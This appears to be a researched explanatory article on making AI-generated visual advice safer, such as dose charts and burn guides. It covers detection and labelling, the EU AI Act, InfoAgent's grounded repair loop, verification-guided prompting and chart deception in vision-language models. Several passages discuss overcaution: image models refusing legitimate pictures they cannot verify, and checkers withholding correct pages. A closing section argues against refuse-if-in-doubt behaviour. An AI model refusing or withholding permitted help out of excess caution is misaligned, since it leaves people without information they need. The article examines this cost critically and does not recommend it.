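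Checking a picture with more than one method helps, up to a point. Ali ran five methods, including the SynthID checker, on the same 400 pictures. Treating a picture as generated if any one method flagged it caught 98 percent of the generated pictures but wrongly flagged 28 percent of the real ones. Requiring two methods to agree cut the false alarms to 2 percent and still caught 91.5 percent of the generated pictures. But different methods can miss the same pictures. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), an October test of 24 detector set-ups, 222 of 600 AI images passed as real in at least three-quarters of the set-ups.

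### What a label does to belief

With a visible label, nobody has to detect that content is AI-generated, but readers may take the label as a comment on accuracy. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2024 with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. People apparently assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

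If pictures work the same way, an AI label on the dose chart would make the parent slightly more cautious whether the doses are right or wrong. That caution is useful when the doses are wrong, but the label wouldn't help the parent tell whether they are.

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled content. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting warnings on some false headlines made people a little more likely to believe other false headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect, because readers seemed to assume that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong. Those warnings concerned accuracy, so an AI label might not have the same effect. But if most generated charts had visible labels, viewers could mistake a chart from a tool that doesn't add them for a pharmacist's work.

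### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers that build generative systems to mark generated images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use these systems must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties began on August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply.

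The dose chart would need a hidden mark from the provider, but it might not need a visible one. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, and a page of doses may not fit that definition. The user's duties don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so the relative who shared the chart wouldn't have to label it.

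The code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It offers an optional EU icon in three variants for visible labels. Companies that sign the code can expect simpler enforcement, and OpenAI reports that it and several other major providers have signed. The code doesn't require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, so many written answers about a dose wouldn't need one.

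China went further on visible labels. Its rules, in force since September 1, 2025, generally require services that generate realistic images to put a visible label on each image and a hidden one in its metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label, and warn viewers if they find one or suspect that an AI made the content.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden provenance data, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. In 2025 lawmakers moved the start date to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large social networks and mass messaging services from January 2027. These services must show users any provenance data they detect, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. If they comply, the dose chart's credentials could survive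 being uploaded to a group chat, though a screenshot would still lose them.

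## What would make visual advice from a chatbot safer to rely on?

The assistant has to get the facts right while it prepares a picture, because labels can't correct a wrong dose. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, and each catches some errors, but one of the most thorough systems still made at least one error in 41 percent of infographics.

### Tying every element to a source

*InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that collects its sources before it plans a page. It divides them into short passages and links every fact on the page to at least one passage. In a burn guide, "20 minutes" might link to a sentence in a hospital leaflet. The system leaves out any fact it can't find support for.

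The plan also records where each element goes, which other elements depend on it, and what to check once the page is made. An image generator draws the hand and the tap. Code adds the words, numbers, charts and source notes, and a separate step places the arrows and labels.

InfoAgent then checks each requirement and records a pass, a fail or "unknown". Suppose the cooling time has come out as "2 minutes". The repair loop would work like this:

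1. InfoAgent traces the failure to one element, the number under the tap.
2. It uses the plan to find everything that depends on that number, such as an arrow pointing to it.
3. It tries the smallest repair first, which here means retyping the number.
4. It reruns the checks. It keeps the repair only if the number now passes or fewer critical requirements remain unresolved. Critical items that had already passed must still pass, and so must everything outside the affected area.
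5. If the repair doesn't qualify, InfoAgent undoes it and tries a larger area, up to the whole page. It stops after three rounds at most.

In a test on 120 pages, these local repairs changed 12 percent of the page area on average, while regenerating the page changed 67 percent. Local repairs introduced new errors on 3 percent of pages and regeneration on 10 percent. Smaller changes leave less to recheck when a user asks a chatbot to fix one number.

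### How much InfoAgent improved accuracy

Li and colleagues tested InfoAgent and several other systems on IGenBench, the set of 600 infographic requests. Nano Banana Pro had got 49 percent of those infographics entirely right. InfoAgent used Qwen-Image, a much weaker generator, for its drawings.

| System | Questions passed | Infographics wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image alone | 43% | 2% |
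| Qwen-Image with InfoAgent's plan as its prompt | 50% | 5% |
| Gen-Searcher (adds web search) | 76% | 20% |
| GenClaw (sketches in code before drawing) | 79% | 27% |
| Whole page written as code | 82% | 32% |
| InfoAgent without repairs | 88% | 45% |
| InfoAgent | 93% | 59% |

A good plan helped little when Qwen-Image drew the whole page. Most of the improvement came from using code to draw the parts that had to be exact, and repairs added another 14 points.

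InfoAgent's ten-point lead over Nano Banana Pro is less certain, because Li and colleagues took the Nano Banana Pro score from the original benchmark instead of testing the model themselves. Qwen-Image passed 43 percent of questions in their run and 36 percent in the original, so their set-up may produce slightly higher scores.

The researchers also built a harder test with 200 requests, 34 of them on public health, and gave the systems a fixed set of authoritative sources. InfoAgent met every requirement on 28.5 percent of pages and all the critical requirements, such as exact values and the main claim, on 61.5 percent.

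InfoAgent's most useful feature may be that it can certify a page when every critical check passes. Of all 200 pages, 77 (38.5 percent) failed a critical requirement, compared with 9 (7.8 percent) of the 115 that InfoAgent certified. A chatbot that showed users only certified pages would have withheld 68 of the 77 failing pages, along with 17 good ones.

Versions of Google's Gemini did the planning, the online checks and the main grading, so they could miss the same problems. A human audit of 80 pages is somewhat reassuring because the grader agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other.

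A certificate also can't show that the sources were right. When InfoAgent had to find its own sources for 80 of the requests, the share of fully correct pages fell from 30 to 25 percent. With conflicting sources included, it fell to 20 percent. The sample is too small to measure these drops precisely, but the direction makes sense. If InfoAgent relied on a website that wrongly recommends butter for burns, it could produce a carefully referenced page that repeats the advice.

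InfoAgent averaged 72 seconds and 17 cents per page, compared with 18 seconds and 4 cents for Qwen-Image alone. A developer might reasonably accept the extra time and cost for a dose chart but not for a birthday card.

### Checking a claim before drawing it

A much easier remedy is to tell the image model to check the claim before drawing the picture. Ye and colleagues, who documented the verification-generation gap, call this Verification-Guided Prompting. They put a short instruction before the user's request, telling the model to judge the central claim from its own knowledge and draw the picture only if it is confident the claim is true. Otherwise, the instruction tells it to refuse and explain that it couldn't verify the claim.

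With this instruction, Nano Banana 2 failed to produce a fully convincing picture of the false claim in 93 percent of attempts, GPT Image 2 in 76 percent, Seedream 5.0 Flash in 68 percent and Grok Imagen 2.0 in 36 percent. These figures include both refusals and pictures that conveyed the claim imperfectly.

Six existing filters generally did much worse than the new instruction. A keyword filter stopped only 9 percent of attempts with GPT Image 2. But on Grok, an older image filter called Q16 stopped 33 percent, nearly as many as the instruction did.

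These results are hard to combine with the earlier ones because Ye and colleagues don't specify which prompts they used in the defence test. In their main test, GPT Image 2 fell short on 23 percent of false claims with no added defence. The keyword filter's 9 percent would make no sense on those same prompts, so the defence test probably used prompts that had already succeeded, or harder ones.

Ye and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate pictures the instruction would block. The nearest evidence is that, when asked directly, the four models correctly recognised between 93 and 99 percent of true claims. This suggests that the instruction would block few legitimate pictures of well-known facts. But it also requires models to refuse whatever they can't verify, without giving them a web search, so they could wrongly reject a map of this week's flooding or a newly revised vaccination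 schedule.

Seedream may be an example of this problem. When asked, it recognised only 46 percent of the false claims, yet the instruction stopped 68 percent of attempts. It may have refused some of the extra ones only because it was unsure about the claims.

The instruction covers only the central claim, so it can miss wrong details in the answer to an honest request. A burn guide's central claim, that running water helps a burn, is true, but the model could still print the wrong number of minutes to keep the burn under water. InfoAgent's method of checking each element is better suited to catching that error.

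A bare refusal is also a poor answer for someone who believes butter helps burns, because they might look for a poster elsewhere. It would be more useful for the chatbot to explain in a sentence why butter is a bad idea and offer a poster that shows a burn being held under the tap.

### Drawing the exact parts with code

In *Infogen*, Ghosh, Garimella and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns a written document into a page of several charts. Language models first extract a plan with the chart types, axes, numbers and positions. Another model then writes Python code from the plan, and a feedback module reviews the code for up to five rounds.

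The best version of Infogen transferred 89.6 percent of the document's statistics into the plan correctly, so about one in ten was wrong or missing before any drawing began. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and no special training, scored 88.6 percent. Infogen had a larger advantage in page structure, getting the number of charts right 75 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-4o.

These models date from 2024, so newer ones may extract numbers better. Ghosh and colleagues compared Infogen only with other systems that write code, so their results can't show whether writing code is more accurate than using an image generator.

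In the InfoAgent experiments, 32 percent of infographics were correct when the whole page was written as code, compared with 2 percent when Qwen-Image generated them. Nano Banana Pro's published score was higher still, at 49 percent, so a strong image generator can beat code on whole pages. This may be partly because IGenBench also tests decorations, which code tends to draw badly.

The best evidence for combining code with generated images comes from a version of InfoAgent in which the image generator drew the text and charts as well as the pictures. The share of pages that met every critical requirement fell from 61.5 to 38.5 percent, the largest drop from any change Li and colleagues tried. Pages written entirely as code were less attractive, and 3.5 percent of them failed to appear.

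*PaperBanana* recommends using an image generator for sparse plots and code for dense ones, because its generator performed poorly mainly on dense plots. That rule is risky for visual advice. A dose chart with three rows is sparse, but one wrong digit in it could harm a child. The choice between a generator and code should depend more on the harm an error could cause than on the number of data points.

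### Having a model inspect the finished picture

*PaperBanana* also includes a critic, a model that compares each finished diagram with the source text and generates instructions for revising it. On a faithfulness scale where 50 means as faithful as diagrams made by people, the system scored 30.7 without the critic, 38.3 after one round of revision and 45.8 after three.

That gain is less impressive than it looks because Nano Banana Pro scored 43.0 when simply asked for the diagram. An earlier stage of *PaperBanana*, which improves the style, had removed technical details and lowered the score, so much of the critic's work was putting details back. The critic also often missed arrows that pointed the wrong way or started in the wrong place.

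Charts are another weak point. *The Perils of Chart Deception*, the study of more than 16,000 responses, asked ten models the same neutral question about two charts of each dataset, one drawn honestly and one with a misleading design. Inverting the vertical axis, so that a rising line appeared to fall, significantly misled all ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and detected the reversal in 79 of 100 charts.

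Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, extended this work with a measure that separates deception from ordinary mistakes. Each question has seven ordered answers, from a strong decrease to a strong increase, for example. For each pair of charts:

deception = distance from the right answer on the misleading chart − distance from the right answer on the honest chart

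Suppose the right answer is 6, and a model picks 5 on the honest chart and 2 on the misleading one. Its errors are 1 and 4, so the deception is 3. The table shows averages for five of the models. The last column covers all eight misleading designs in the study.

| Model | Upside-down axis | Axis not starting at zero | All eight designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
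| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.09 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Mahbub and colleagues then tried a two-step remedy. One model wrote out the chart's data, axes and scales in a structured form, without any warning that the chart might mislead. A second model answered the question using both that description and the picture. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average deception from 0.099 to 0.024 and helped most of the other models too.

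None of these models is current, and a newer one might do better. The researchers also made their charts with ordinary charting software, so the shapes matched the axes and a careful reader could recover the true values. An image generator can draw a bar whose height contradicts its label, like the earlier bar for 47 drawn at 52, and writing out the data from the labels wouldn't expose that mistake.

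InfoAgent's checks were more accurate on text and shapes drawn by code, where they scored 96 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Checks that required a model to interpret what a picture meant scored 83. Checking is therefore worthwhile, but it works best on pages that a developer has made easy to check.

### What developers ask of their models

Even with better tools, the assistant must decide whether to draw a picture and how much confidence to convey. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The 2025 version had rules on expressing uncertainty, avoiding factual errors, and providing information without giving regulated advice, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi. Regulated advice normally requires a licensed professional,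 such as a doctor or lawyer.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it uses to train Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to be honest and helpful, and mention separate guidelines on medical advice. The honesty principles, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, include being truthful, calibrated and non-deceptive. "Calibrated" means the model's stated confidence should match how likely it is to be right.

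Google bans medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, and the ban applies directly to Nano Banana 2's pictures. However, it gives no guidance for a page that is probably right but has one doubtful number.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's principles are broad enough to cover diagrams. A calibrated assistant shouldn't print a guess in the same bold type as an established fact, and a chart with an upside-down axis would be deceptive. But the principles leave open where in a picture the doubt should go. The 2025 Model Spec did have a rule about preset voices for speech, so OpenAI had considered at least one form of output besides text.

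Written rules also need testing. *SpecEval* (2025) turned developers' published rules into test questions and had language models grade the answers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average and did worse on regulated advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's then-current constitution 84 percent of the time. The two companies' rules differ, so the scores don't show which model behaved better.

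Those results concern language models from 2025 and provide little evidence about pictures. Given the verification-generation gap, a model that behaves well when answering direct questions may not do so when drawing. Developers would need to test both with the same facts.

### Putting sources and doubts inside the picture

When a chatbot writes "check this with a pharmacist" in the text below a dose chart, a relative who sends on only the image forwards the chart without the warning. InfoAgent has a similar weakness, because it lists unresolved items in a certificate separate from the page.

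A picture that gives advice should show its most important context. For a burn guide, that would include the source, the date of the guidance, the country and age group it applies to, and a short web address where the reader can check it. Code should add these details, since an image generator could misspell the address or get the date wrong.

A source line can also do harm. Nadarevic and colleagues found that people are more likely to believe a statement when it comes from a credible source. If a chatbot has adapted a hospital's leaflet, putting the hospital's logo on the new version would wrongly suggest that the hospital had approved it. Labelling it "AI-made, based on", followed by the leaflet's title and date, would be more honest.

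Uncertainty and exceptions are harder to show in a drawing than in writing. A sentence can include "usually" or "in adults", but a drawing of a bandaged hand shows only one case. A general warning at the bottom doesn't tell the reader which part is doubtful and is easy to crop out. A note beside the doubtful item, such as "adults only" next to a dose, is more useful and more likely to stay in the image.

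If the assistant is unsure about a fact that could hurt someone if it is wrong, it should leave that fact out of the picture and discuss it in text. For example, leaving a dose blank and adding the words "ask a pharmacist" is safer than showing a guess marked with an asterisk.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how people respond when generated advice includes notes about its own uncertainty. Research on AI labels gives some reason for concern, because labels made people trust headlines less whether they were true or false. Specific notes might avoid that problem by showing readers which part is doubtful. A useful experiment would give people the same burn guide, containing a mistake, with no warning, a general warning or a specific note, then count how many followed the mistake and how many ignored correct advice.

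### The burn guide, reworked

The request "burn guide, one page" could come from someone who has just burnt a hand or from someone making a notice for an office kitchen. The assistant should therefore begin with one line of text telling anyone with a fresh burn to hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes. InfoAgent took an average of 72 seconds to produce a page, which is too long to wait for that instruction.

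The assistant should then look for an existing illustrated guide from a health service or first-aid organisation. If it finds a suitable one, it should show its picture unchanged, with a link and a date. Redrawing the picture would add a chance of error for little benefit. A new picture makes more sense if no official guide exists, or if the existing one isn't in the user's language or is too complicated for them.

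For a new guide, the assistant could divide the work as follows.

| Part of the answer | Best form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First instruction for a fresh burn | Text or speech, at once | The person shouldn't wait for a picture |
| Hand under a tap | Generated drawing | The action matters more than the exact shape of the hand |
| "20 minutes", step numbers and arrows | Code | One wrong digit or arrow can change the advice |
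| Source, date and age group | Code, inside the picture | They need to stay with the picture when someone shares it |
| Medicine doses | Text, with a reference to the packet or a pharmacist | The right dose can depend on age, weight and the product |
| Whether to see a doctor | Text, with follow-up questions | The answer depends on the burn and the person |
| What a serious burn looks like | Official photographs of several skin colours | Generated medical pictures are often wrong and may show only white skin |

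The same approach works for other subjects. A generated drawing can show which way to turn a screwdriver, but a wiring diagram should come from the manufacturer. For an evacuation route, the assistant should show the authority's current map, because even a perfect copy of yesterday's map could lead someone towards a fire.

Before sending an illustrated burn guide, the assistant should check each instruction against its source and inspect the finished page for missing words and wrong arrows. If it can't resolve a critical check, it can send the instructions as text, so the user still has something to act on, and explain why there is no picture.

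### The cost of too much caution

Pictures can help people understand physical tasks, and someone who can't read well may depend on them. A developer could avoid most bad visual advice by having the chatbot refuse to draw any, but that person may then search for a picture elsewhere and find bad advice, such as a poster recommending butter for burns.

Askell and colleagues argue against this kind of caution. They want Claude to help people, but not in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They also worry about rigid rules, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking. A burn guide that tells everyone with a pink fingertip to see a doctor would have a similar fault, and readers might start to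 ignore the warning for burns that do need a doctor.

OpenAI takes a similar position on difficult subjects, writing in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. A teacher who wants a picture of the butter myth, clearly crossed out, should be able to get one.

InfoAgent's model-based checks return "unknown" when they aren't confident enough to decide. In experiments at the default setting, 9.8 percent of their decisions were wrong and 5.8 percent of critical items remained unknown. A stricter setting cut wrong decisions to 6.2 percent but raised the share of unknown critical items to 15 percent.

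Those percentages grow quickly over a whole page. As an invented example, suppose a burn guide has five critical items that need a model's judgment, and the chatbot withholds the page if any of them is unknown. If the items are independent, it would withhold 26 percent of pages at the default setting and 56 percent at the stricter one:

1 − 0.942⁵ ≈ 0.26

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

The stricter setting might be right for children's medicine doses, where a wrong number can be dangerous and a pharmacist can supply the right one. It would be excessive for a guide to folding a bandage, where most errors would only mean folding it again. A developer who applied it to everything would withhold many correct pages to prevent mostly minor errors.
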